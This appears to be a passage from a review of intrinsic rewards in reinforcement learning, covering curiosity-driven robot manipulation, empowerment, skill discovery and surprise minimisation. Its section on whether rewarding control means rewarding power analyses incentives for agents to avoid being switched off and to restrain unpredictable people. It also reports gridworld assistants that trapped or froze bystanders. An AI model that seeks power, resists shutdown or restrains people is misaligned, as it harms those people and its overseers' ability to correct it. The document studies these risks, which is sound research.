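Most of the agents described so far explored by moving to new rooms, levels or parts of a maze. A robot arm fixed to a table cannot travel, so most of what it can discover lies in the objects within its reach, and it can move for a very long time without touching any of them. Even so, several simulated arms trained only on intrinsic reward have learned to push, lift and stack blocks.

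### Why prediction error leads to contact

Suppose a forward model predicts the next positions of an arm and of a cube on a table. The arm's joints respond to commands in much the same way every time, so the model soon predicts them well. A cube that nothing touches stays where it is, so its position is even easier to predict. The largest remaining errors come from contact. When the gripper hits the cube, where the cube goes depends on the speed, the friction and the exact point of impact, and the model has trained on few examples.

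Each new way of moving the cube also gives the model more numbers to predict. A cube that slides on a flat table changes in two coordinates and one angle. A lifted cube can also change height and tilt about two more axes. If the reward is the squared error over all these numbers, the agent can get more reward for lifting the cube than for sliding it, until the model learns to predict lifting too.

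The argument doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever reach this stage, because the agent has to touch the cube by accident before it can learn that touching it brings reward.

### Two cubes and 100,000 episodes

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, watched what an agent did over a long period of training on prediction error alone. Their method, SelMo, gives the reward

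r_t = tanh( η ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² )

where f is the forward model and η, set to 10, scales the error. The tanh function keeps the reward below 1. SelMo stores past experience and trains both the forward model and the policy on random samples from it, so the policy also learns from situations that the agent has not visited recently.

The agent controlled a simulated JACO arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. A bin with sloping walls sat in front of the arm and held a red cube and a blue cube of the same size. Each episode lasted 20 seconds, so the 100,000 episodes add up to about 23 days of simulated time.

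The agent approached both cubes very early in training and pushed them around. It soon found that pushing a cube up a sloping wall made it easier to pick up. At about 15,000 episodes, it began to favour the red cube and lift it for sustained periods. By about 25,000 episodes, it could reliably pick up a cube without using the slopes.

After about 40,000 episodes the agent carried cubes over long distances, at a lower height, and deliberately took them out of the workspace. At around 70,000 it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 it started moving both cubes at once. It never began to spin endlessly, a behaviour other researchers had seen in curious agents.

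Groth and colleagues suggest that the agent came to prefer the red cube because it had discovered how to lift it, which made the cube's height another source of surprise. The reward doesn't favour either cube, so the preference presumably began by chance. They also describe the agent's balancing of a cube on its edge as an investigation of the cubes' stability. A simpler explanation is that the agent did this because it is hard to predict which way the cube will fall.

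Pushing, lifting and balancing all count as emergent, since the reward has no term for cubes and the agent saw no demonstrations. The evidence is stronger for reaching and lifting, which Groth and colleagues measured every 100 episodes, than for carrying and balancing, which they identified by watching the agent. They report that varied behaviour emerged consistently, though the detailed timeline comes from a single training run.

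### A humanoid that must not fall over

The same method trained a simulated OP3, a small humanoid robot with 20 joints. The agent learned to balance over roughly its first 2,000 episodes, then began to stumble forwards and backwards. After about 30,000 episodes it swung its arms to take bigger steps, and at nearly 40,000 it stood on one foot with the other leg stretched out. Around then it also learned to catch itself when it fell backwards, which led it to discover sitting down. At about 55,000 episodes it returned to walking, and could now turn quickly and leap backwards safely.

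The simulator ended an episode early if the robot's hip angle moved more than 15° from upright. Because the reward is never negative, a longer episode gives the agent more total reward. If each step earns 0.1 on average, a full episode of 200 steps earns 20, while a fall after 30 steps earns 3. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to stay upright that had little to do with what the forward model still had to learn. Burda and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their game-playing agents to rule out this kind of incentive.

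The rule almost completely explains the agent's balance. It probably also explains why the agent learned to sit but not to lie down or roll, since a robot can sit with an upright torso. The rule did not specify arm-swinging, turning or leaping, but it ruled out crawling and every other way of moving with the body tilted, which left walking as one of the few ways to get around. Groth and colleagues report no run without the rule, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the walking depended on it.

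### Why skills disappear, and how to keep them

An agent trained on prediction error learns behaviours whose results its forward model predicts badly, and it loses these skills as the predictions improve. As the model gets better at predicting lifted cubes, for example, lifting earns less reward, and training shifts the policy towards whatever the model still predicts badly. Because the policy is a single network, the changes that produce the new behaviour can overwrite the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

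This fading suits an exploration bonus but is a drawback when the goal is to prepare the agent for later tasks, because the final policy may be worse at lifting objects than one from much earlier in training.

Groth and colleagues saved a snapshot of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained an agent on a new task, lifting the red cube, and rewarded it only for success. The agent had a fresh policy for this task and could also use five snapshots, which stayed fixed. The researchers drew all five at random from either the first, second or third 10,000 episodes.

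This was compared with SAC-X, a method that learns several tasks side by side. SAC-X was given extra rewards for reaching and moving the red cube, as a hand-made curriculum. Snapshots from the second and third periods sped up learning considerably, and the agent did about as well as with the curriculum. Results are averages over five runs.

This shows that the snapshots preserved something useful, but the test was favourable. The curious agent had already learned to lift the red cube during those periods, so some of the snapshots probably came close to solving the task on their own. It had also practised for up to 30,000 episodes before the new task began. A harder test would use a task the agent had never discovered, such as stacking. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to tell which snapshots are worth keeping.

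### Keeping a model instead of a policy

Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, regard snapshots as a temporary fix. Their method, CEE-US, keeps what the agent has learned about how objects move, which stays useful after the objects are no longer novel.

CEE-US trains an ensemble of forward models and uses their disagreement as the reward. Each model is a graph neural network, which treats every object as a separate node. To predict what happens to object i, the network first computes a message from each other object j and then combines the messages:

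e_ij = g_edge(s_i, s_j, c)

ŝ_i = s_i + g_node(s_i, c, combined e_ij)

Here s_i is the object's current state, ŝ_i is its predicted next state, and c contains the robot's state and its action. The functions g_edge and g_node are the same for every object, so experience with one pair of blocks improves the predictions for all the others.

At each step, a planner uses the models to simulate many action sequences, picks the one with the highest total disagreement, carries out the first action in that sequence and plans again. Unlike prediction error, disagreement can be calculated before the agent acts, so the planner can steer it towards a collision several steps away.

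In a simulated task with a robot arm and several blocks, the agent was repeatedly moving a block after eight rounds of training. It was picking blocks up after about 30 rounds, and throwing and flipping them after about 50. Thirty rounds correspond to about 40 minutes of simulated interaction, whereas the first sustained lifting in SelMo came after about 83 hours. These times can't be compared fairly because SelMo had to control nine joints, while the agent in the block task moved, opened and closed the gripper directly.

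On the same blocks, agents that trained a policy on random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or one-step disagreement rarely touched the blocks even after 300 rounds. An agent with the same planner as CEE-US, but with ordinary networks instead of object-based models, eventually learned to handle them, though much more slowly than CEE-US. In a simpler world with four objects to push around a flat surface, it needed about ten times as much experience as CEE-US. The planner therefore accounts for much of the difference, and the object-based models mainly speed up learning.

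To test the agent on a task, Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the planner's disagreement reward with a reward for that task. They call this "zero-shot" because the models receive no further training, although a person still has to write the task's reward. In the flat world, the task was to bring all four objects to one spot. After 100 rounds of play, CEE-US brought 70% of the objects there, while the version with ordinary networks brought 8%. After 250 rounds, both brought about 90%, but only CEE-US also worked with three or five objects.

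### A reward for regular arrangements

CEE-US could also stack blocks, but not very reliably. Rewarding disagreement between models favours actions whose results are hard to predict, such as throwing and flipping. The models' predictions differ little when a block rests securely on another, so the agent gets little practice at building.

Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, therefore added a reward for order, called RaIR. It lists a relation between every pair of blocks, such as the distance between them from left to right and from front to back, rounded to a grid. The reward is the negative entropy of this list:

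r = Σ_x p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of pairs that have relation x. The more often the same relation recurs, the higher the reward.

Four blocks form six pairs. If the blocks are scattered and all six relations differ, the entropy is log₂ 6 (about 2.58 bits). In an evenly spaced row, three pairs are one space apart, two are two spaces apart and one is three spaces apart, which gives an entropy of about 1.46 bits. In a tower, every pair has a horizontal distance of zero, so the entropy is zero and the reward is at its maximum.

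When the planner had a perfect copy of the simulator, it built rows, symmetrical patterns and even a tower of all six blocks. When the agent had to learn its own models and regularity was its only reward, it often arranged the blocks in a line and then left them alone for the rest of the episode, because any touch would spoil the pattern. The researchers therefore combined regularity with disagreement, so that the agent would keep experimenting.

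After this free play, they tested the learned models on building and other tasks. The table gives average success rates over five runs, and its last column shows the planner's results with a perfect model.

| Later task | Disagreement (CEE-US) | Regularity | Both | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three | 40% | 64% | 75% | 99% |
| Two towers of two | 52% | 62% | 77% | 97% |
| Pyramid of five | 14% | 25% | 49% | 82% |
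| Pyramid of six | 2% | 10% | 18% | 81% |
| Pick and place, six blocks | 90% | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| Throwing, four blocks | 49% | 21% | 32% | 97% |
| Flipping, four blocks | 73% | 65% | 63% | 100% |

The combination clearly improved building and made throwing worse. An agent has limited time to play, and a reward that directs it towards stable structures leaves it less time to practise other skills. Whether the regularity reward helps therefore depends on which tasks come later.

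It is also doubtful that the towers are emergent. Sancaktar and colleagues calculated regularity from horizontal positions alone, which makes a tower the best possible arrangement. With height included, a row on the ground scores the same as a tower. They acknowledge that leaving height out introduces a bias towards vertical structures. Although the reward has no explicit term for towers, it specifies them almost as closely as a reward for new scenery specifies progress in Mario.

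### How much the designer supplied

*Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more generally. It argues that existing intrinsic rewards require a designer to choose the variables they apply to, and so still depend on the expertise they were meant to replace.

The state in SelMo consisted of 72 numbers, of which only 24 described the robot. The other 48 described the two cubes, including their position, rotation, speed and location relative to the gripper. Sixteen of these gave the cubes' type and size, which never changed, but the other 32 strongly influenced the reward. SelMo also put all the values on a common scale, so a change in a cube's height could matter as much as a change in a joint. In a camera image, by contrast, the same cube might take up a few dozen pixels, and the moving arm would dominate the prediction error.

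Whether a robot learns to push an object can depend on which parts of the state its exploration bonus covers. In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to push a box to a target, with a task reward only for success. One version added a bonus from random network distillation on the full state, including the robot's own position and movement. That robot wandered about and never learned to push. When the researchers calculated the same bonus from the state of the box alone, the robot became one of the best at the simplest task and also had notable success when walls stood in the way.

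Yuan and colleagues conclude that a bonus meant to teach a robot to handle objects should be based on the objects. This is good engineering advice, but it also supports the objection, because someone has to specify which numbers describe the box.

A state that lists the objects separately helps a great deal, but CEE-US provides some evidence that it isn't enough on its own. Its experiments left out the blocks' positions relative to the gripper, which were considered privileged information, and the agent still learned to lift. Agents using older curiosity methods rarely touched the same blocks.

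The workspace matters too. The sloping walls of SelMo's bin helped the arm make its first lifts. Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the table in their simulation with a large plane so that blocks could not fall off. Both simulations divide practice into short episodes, and a simulator can put back a cube that the arm has carried or thrown out of reach. On a real table, a person would have to fetch the cube, or the robot would have to learn to do so.

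Agents can also learn a skill by having to avoid mistakes they cannot undo. In *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, Belousov and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot had to push a ball up a tilted table to a target and could not recover a dropped ball until the next episode. An agent rewarded for information gain learned to balance the ball on its gripper before it had ever received a task reward, because it could explore the table only while it kept the ball. Agents without the information reward had not found the target after 10,000 episodes. The table's slope and the rule about dropped balls made balancing necessary, much as the 15° rule did for the humanoid.

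The objection is therefore largely right about what these agents explored. Designers chose the objects, made them stand out in the state and kept them within reach. The agents worked out through practice how to grasp a cube or use a sloping wall to lift it, which the designers had not specified.

### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

CEE-US needed about six and a half hours of simulated play for its results with the blocks, short enough to suggest that a real arm could learn the same way. Recent work with physical robots has instead mostly had the robot explore in simulation and then transferred the finished skill to hardware.

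Yuan and colleagues' main method rewards a robot for gaining influence over a box. The resulting policy ran on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training, and pushed a 5.5-kilogram box around an obstacle. An external motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and its surroundings, so the policy still relied on being given this information. They show that the transfer worked but give no success rate.

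*ContactExplorer* (2026) applies a similar approach to robot hands, with a reward for covering many kinds of contact. It trained separate policies for five simulated hands. Replaying actions from the simulation on a real 16-joint hand consistently turned an object by 90°. The replay was open-loop, meaning the hand did not adjust its movements to what happened.

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes tasks for a simulated robot to practise and writes programs to carry them out. The system favours tasks that combine objects and skills it has rarely tried and that have an estimated success rate of about half. It saves successful programs as reusable skills, which avoids the forgetting that affected SelMo's policy. On two simple tasks, a real arm succeeded 31 times out of 80 with these skills and 24 times out of 80 without them. If the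 skills made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about one comparison in four.

Some physical robots do explore for themselves, but with more help. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a Franka arm that had to find out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, then pick the one with the most friction and balance the stacked cubes. It succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 8% to 42% for three altered versions of the method. The designers decided in advance which properties the arm should investigate. The real arm in *EMPIRIC* (2026), which experiments with dominoes, a fan and a button, also depends on ready-made manipulation skills and a supplied way of turning camera images into object states.

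None of these projects repeats SelMo on hardware by training a real arm from scratch with only curiosity rewards. Safety is one likely reason. *PlayPolicy* (2026) points out that curiosity rewards produce broad exploration but do not steer a robot towards the safe contact with objects that skilled handling requires. A real arm may break its fingers by slamming a cube into the floor, which a simulated arm can do thousands of times without damage. *PlayPolicy* therefore has the robot learn from people's play instead.

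## Rewarding control: empowerment and skill discovery

A robot arm trained on prediction error can earn reward by slamming a cube into the floor, because it is hard to predict where the cube will end up. A reward for control instead favours actions whose results the agent can choose. The two main versions are empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where it can bring about many different outcomes, and skill discovery, which rewards it for learning many behaviours with recognisably different results.

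### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the messages sent and its later observations as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information that the actions could carry. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the empowerment of a state s as

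E(s) = max_ω I(a; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of K actions, s′ is the state after the last of them, and ω is a probability distribution over action sequences. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that s′ reveals about a. It is the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

I(a; s′ | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | a, s)

The first term is large when many different outcomes occur, and the second when the outcome remains uncertain even once the actions are known. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) accordingly describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability.

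If the result of every action is certain, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in K steps. Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. In the open, it can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Against a wall it can reach 9 cells (3.17 bits), and in a corner only 6 (2.58 bits). An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore moves away from corners and walls.

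The maximum over ω matters because more action sequences lead to some cells than to others. Of the 25 two-step sequences, five end in the starting cell. An agent that chose among all 25 uniformly at random would convey 3.54 bits. It reaches 3.70 bits by choosing sequences that share an end cell less often, so that it ends up in each cell equally often.

Empowerment also handles the noisy television well. If a button switches to one of 32 channels at random, the picture shows little more than whether the agent pressed the button, so empowerment is about 0.9 bits. With a remote control that has 32 working buttons, one for each channel, it is 5 bits. Prediction error gives more reward for the random button, because a working remote soon becomes predictable.

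### A box the agent can push

If a fixed box sits in the cell to the agent's right, it blocks two of the 13 cells and empowerment falls to log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. If the agent can push the box by walking into it, the state includes the positions of both the agent and the box. Within two steps, the agent can reach 11 states where the box has not moved, four where it has moved one cell, and one where it has moved two cells. With these 16 states, empowerment is 4 bits, which is higher than anywhere in the empty room.

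A reward for control can therefore favour handling objects, but only if the state includes those objects. If the state includes only the agent's position, the agent can reach the same 13 cells with or without the movable box.

Mohamed and Rezende found the same pattern with a five-step horizon in an agent that worked directly from images. Empowerment was low near a fixed box, high near a movable one and highest beside a row of four. In a room with a key and a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door.

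In a maze filling with lava, the agent protected itself by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. It also learned to keep away from a predator in a simple physics simulation. The reward has no term for walls or predators, so both behaviours count as emergent. However, the evidence is limited to traced paths through a few small worlds, with no success rates over repeated runs.

### Estimating empowerment from experience

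The standard exact method for computing empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through every action sequence and every state. With N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, the computation required grows as N^K × S². Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, which is manageable in a room of 400 cells. Adding four movable boxes to that room multiplies the number of states by about a billion, the number of ways the boxes can be arranged.

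Mohamed and Rezende replace the exact calculation with a lower bound that a neural network can learn:

I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[ log q(a | s′, s) ]

The network q, called the decoder, receives the states before and after a series of actions and estimates which actions the agent took. If it can recover them reliably, they must have had distinguishable effects on the state. The decoder learns from the agent's own experience, so the method doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

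For example, suppose an agent in a corner picks one of four moves at random, which carries 2 bits. The decoder can identify the two moves that lead to new cells with certainty. The other two run into walls, so half the time the decoder has to split its probability evenly between them. The bound is then 2 − ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. The true one-step empowerment of the corner is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which the agent could reach by running into walls less often. An untrained decoder gives each move a probability of 1/4, which makes the bound zero.

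The estimate can therefore fall short because the decoder is poor or because the policy does not fully use its options. Belikov calls the information conveyed by the agent's actual policy "on-policy empowerment", to distinguish it from the maximum. Most practical methods reward this quantity, or a bound on it, instead of empowerment itself.

Mohamed and Rezende could also compute the exact values in worlds with at most 400 states, and there the best places according to the bound were also the best according to the exact values. This is reassuring about the method, but in larger worlds there are no exact values to check the bound against.

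### Tests with sparse rewards

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, tested whether a reward for control helps simulated robot arms learn to lift objects. They expected a curiosity reward to favour knocking a box off a table and a control reward to favour pushing or lifting it. To make control practical to calculate, they looked only one action ahead. They measured only control over the object's state, so that the robot could not earn the reward by waving its own arm.

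A randomly moving arm rarely touches the object, and without contact its actions carry no information about where the object goes. The decoder would therefore train almost entirely on examples of zero control. Dai and colleagues solved this by basing the reward mainly on forward-model error early in training and shifting the weight to control later.

In all four lifting tasks, the robots learned faster with this combination than with rewards from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or ensemble disagreement, even though those rewards also used only the object's state. With no intrinsic reward, the simpler of the two robots learned almost nothing. Only the agents rewarded for control learned to pick up a standing cylinder from above, while agents with the curiosity reward knocked it over first.

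The researchers also compared their method with Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which learns from failed attempts by treating the place the object reached as the goal. The task was to move an object to a target on the table or in the air. HER's average success rate stayed near 50%, since half the targets lay on the table and the robot could push the object to them. None of HER's ten runs reached 60%, while three of ten runs with the control reward reached about 100%.

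Those three runs show that the method can work, but not that it works reliably. If both methods were equally likely to produce such a run, all three would come from this method about one time in ten.

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) reports more mixed results in grid worlds. The agent had two predictors of the next observation, one of which also received the action as input. The reward was the amount by which this extra input reduced the prediction error. The table gives the average number of frames each agent took to solve the task over ten runs, with failed runs counted as ten million frames.

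| Task | No intrinsic reward | Novelty reward | Control reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in the third room | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Fetch a ball from behind a locked door | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The control reward helped greatly in the first task, though the novelty reward helped more. In the second task, none of the differences was statistically significant. In the third, agents with the control reward learned significantly faster than both alternatives, but the agent without intrinsic reward also learned quickly, so exploration was not much of an obstacle.

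Rewarding control may not always lead to exploration, even in theory, because an agent that already has many options may have no reason to look for more. Belikov points out that such an agent could stay in a small area and keep switching between the many states available there.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery applies the same mathematics to whole behaviours instead of single actions. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. It trains one policy that receives a label z along with the current state, and the behaviour that goes with each label is called a skill. Training repeats four steps:

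1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a label at random, with every label equally likely. The label stays the same throughout the episode.
2. The policy acts, using both the state and the label.
3. A classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the label from each state the agent visits. It never sees the label or the actions when it makes the estimate.
4. The policy trains on a reward for states that give the label away, and the discriminator trains to identify the labels better.

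The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With eight skills, a state that identifies the label with certainty earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A state that says nothing about the label earns zero, and one that points to the wrong label earns a negative reward.

The policy and the discriminator are trained cooperatively rather than adversarially, since both perform better when the skills are easier to distinguish. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. Eysenbach and colleagues note that maximising this information amounts to maximising the empowerment of an agent whose available actions are its skills.

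Keeping all labels equally likely also matters. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to choose each skill. It chose the more diverse skills more often, so only those received further training, and it soon used just a few.

DIAYN produced a wide range of movements in simulated bodies. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at different speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. These behaviours are emergent because the reward compares labels with states and has no term for running or flipping.

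Skills also gave agents a head start on tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill that scored best on a task and trained it further on the task reward. In all three bodies, it learned faster than a policy that started from random weights. The comparison didn't count the training used to learn the skills beforehand, which is reasonable only if that training takes few resources or serves many tasks.

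### When tiny differences are enough

A robot with eight skills could learn to hold its arm still in eight slightly different positions. If the discriminator can tell the positions apart, every skill earns the full 3 bits. Walking to eight distant parts of a building would earn no more but is much harder to learn.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and added a reward for random actions. Their full objective is

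I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

where S, A and Z stand for states, actions and skills. The second term rewards each skill for varying its actions. Skills that act randomly have to keep some distance from one another, or the discriminator will confuse them. In an empty two-dimensional box, six skills did spread out in different directions. But the skills need to move apart only far enough to remain distinguishable despite the randomness.

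When Dai and colleagues trained their robot to learn five skills with DIAYN alone, it learned to move its arm in different directions but never touched the box. After they added the control reward, the skills included pushing the box in several directions and lifting it. The demonstration was informal, but it shows how an agent can satisfy DIAYN's objective without learning anything about the objects around it. In a navigation experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), none of the DIAYN skills reached the goal.

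*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that the problem can persist even when training succeeds. In its example, an agent that does not know which of two worlds it is in can visit either a state that reveals the answer or one of two "label" states. Going to a label state identifies the skill perfectly, while reading the answer does not, because the answer depends on the world and not on the skill. Every set of skills that maximises DIAYN's objective, judged by its worst result across the two worlds, explores strictly less well than a policy that visits the revealing state.

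### METRA and the distance between skills

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to mutual information, which depends on whether two skills lead to different states but not on how far apart those states are. They replace it with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels. A skill then scores higher if it leads further away.

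METRA measures distance in time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This avoids comparing images pixel by pixel, which says little about how far a robot has travelled. A network φ turns each state into a point on a map with few dimensions, and the agent receives a direction z on this map as its skill. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

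which is the distance covered in the chosen direction. Training also holds φ to a limit: states one step apart may be at most 1 unit apart on the map. Without the limit, the network could increase the reward simply by enlarging the map. A penalty that grows when φ breaks the limit keeps it approximately in force.

If z has length 1, an agent that runs away from its starting point for 100 steps can earn up to 100. An agent that moves its arm into a new position two steps away can earn at most 2, even if a classifier could easily recognise the position. Moving back and forth doesn't help, because for a given map, going back cancels the reward for going forward.

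Park and colleagues tested METRA in five locomotion and manipulation environments. They report that it was the first method to discover varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid directly from images, without a task reward. They also found that pure exploration methods failed to cover the space available to a simulated ant. Such methods may keep finding new combinations of joint angles without moving the robot to new places.

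METRA achieves its wide coverage by leaving out some details of the state. For example, a two-dimensional map can represent running in every direction, but not every position of the legs. This suits a robot that has to get around, but may be less suitable for one that has to handle small objects, since important differences in grip can be only a few time steps apart.

### Comparing control with human play

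In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared empowerment with other intrinsic rewards without training a new agent on each. They recorded agents in Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft task in which the player collects wood. Some agents had trained on the task reward, some on curiosity rewards and some on both, while others acted at random or did nothing. The recordings covered 26 combinations of agent and game and over 2 billion frames.

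For each combination, they calculated information gain, one-step on-policy empowerment and input entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its time over many different pictures. They compared these with the task score and with human similarity (of the pictures seen by either the agent or the human, the share seen by both). To make pictures comparable, they shrank them to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey.

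| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Empowerment came last in both columns, though it tracked human similarity about as well as the task reward did. Matusch and colleagues found that input entropy and information gain were closely related to each other but less so to empowerment, so they suggest that combining empowerment with either of them might help exploration.

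The ranking is uncertain. Even if the 26 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for empowerment's correlation with task reward would run from about 0.03 to 0.69, which includes the other two values. The human sample was also small, with about 250,000 frames per Atari game compared with 100 million for each agent. Input entropy and human similarity both depend on which images an agent saw, so some of their high correlation may come from this shared dependence. The study describes what existing agents did, so it does not show how an agent would behave if it trained on empowerment.

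### Does rewarding control mean rewarding power?

Power, in one ordinary sense, is the ability to bring about whichever of many outcomes one chooses. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens. Training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward, so an agent rewarded for empowerment should tend to seek power.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Turner and colleagues as suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. For most rewards, though, power is useful only as a means. A robot fetching a cup has no use for keys to rooms it will never enter. An agent rewarded for empowerment can gain from every additional key, but the returns diminish because each extra bit of empowerment requires twice as many reachable states.

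The scope of this argument depends partly on the horizon. With a horizon of five steps, a key to a door ten steps away adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. An agent that someone has switched off can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, but a switch-off ten steps ahead does not affect an agent's current five-step empowerment.

An agent rewarded for empowerment over a short horizon can still plan far ahead, because its policy may maximise the total reward over a much longer time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that expects 4 bits at every step values staying on at 400 bits and being switched off at zero. Any reward that is never negative creates this incentive to stay on, as with the humanoid that learned not to fall over. The incentive is hard to avoid with empowerment, because mutual information can't be negative.

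The definition of the state matters just as much. Empowerment counts distinguishable states without regard to their importance. A panel of 20 light switches can offer 20 bits of control to an agent with time to set them all, while a valve that could flood a town offers 1 bit. An agent might therefore spend its time on the switches and never seek the kinds of power that worry people. If the designer defines the state as only the position of a box, the agent has no direct reason to control anything else.

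Other people affect the calculation too. Suppose an agent can set a dial to one of four positions, which gives it 2 bits of control if nobody interferes. If another person resets the dial to a random position half the time, the agent's control drops to about 0.45 bits. The agent could recover the difference by locking the other person out, so the formula rewards it for restraining people who behave unpredictably, even if it has no use for the dial.

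The experiments so far support only the modest version of the argument, that agents protect their control when a threat is near. Agents in small worlds have blocked lava and avoided a predator to preserve their options. These results are not evidence that agents would accumulate power over a long period in a world with people.

### Rewarding someone else's control

A designer can also reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. The assistant then doesn't have to work out what the person wants. For example, unlocking a door lets the person reach more places, wherever they want to go. Researchers have developed several methods of this kind, but Yang and colleagues point out that these methods mostly involve one assistant and one person.

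Yang and colleagues added a bystander who, like the user, tried to reach changing goals on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. At each step, the assistant's reward was the amount of information that the user's next three actions carried about the resulting state. The reward did not include the bystander's control, which the researchers measured afterwards and compared with its level when the assistant acted at random.

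They also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows, for each kind of assistant, how often the bystander lost control in 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
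| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards its goal and then standing on the goal. Others created a narrow passage and blocked it. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it didn't help the user.

Rewarding the user's empowerment did less harm than goal inference when the assistant was powerful. The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. They calculated empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, which reduced the incentive to freeze it. If this is right, an assistant's incentive to restrain other people depends on how its designer models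 them, and a different model might bring back the incentive in the dial example.

These rates measure how often bystanders lost control, but not how much the loss mattered to them. The simulated bystanders also followed fixed rules, whereas real people might object, move out of the way or find another route.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new reward increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, and someone has to decide how much each person's control should count.

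## Rewarding predictability and satisfied needs

Empowerment rewards an agent for having many possible futures, even if it never pursues most of them. Other rewards encourage an agent to keep its surroundings, or its own internal condition, within a familiar range. Staying within that range can take considerable skill when the world keeps disturbing the agent, even though these rewards may seem to give it little reason to act. Some of them also have a fixed upper limit, which seems to make them hard to exploit.

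### A reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states like those it has already seen in the same episode. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". After each step, the program fits a density model to the states so far. The reward for the next state is

r_t = log p_{θ_{t−1}}(s_t)

where θ_{t−1} stands for the parameters of the model fitted up to step t − 1. The total is highest when the agent's states have low entropy, meaning that it keeps returning to a narrow range of them. Because the reward depends on the agent's history, the policy receives θ and the number of steps so far along with the state. It can therefore learn to accept unfamiliar states now in exchange for familiar ones later.

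Suppose a robot outdoors sees one of four kinds of weather at random, and can enter a shelter that always looks the same inside. The density model counts how often each of the five views has appeared and adds one to every count, so that no view has probability zero. After ten steps outdoors, the first view of the shelter has a probability of 1/15 and earns a reward of −3.9 bits, while another step outdoors would earn about −2.1 bits. By the fifth step inside, staying in the shelter earns more than going back outdoors would. After 90 steps inside, each further step earns −0.2 bits.

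Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a cartoon of a robot that builds such a shelter, but none of their experiments involved building one.

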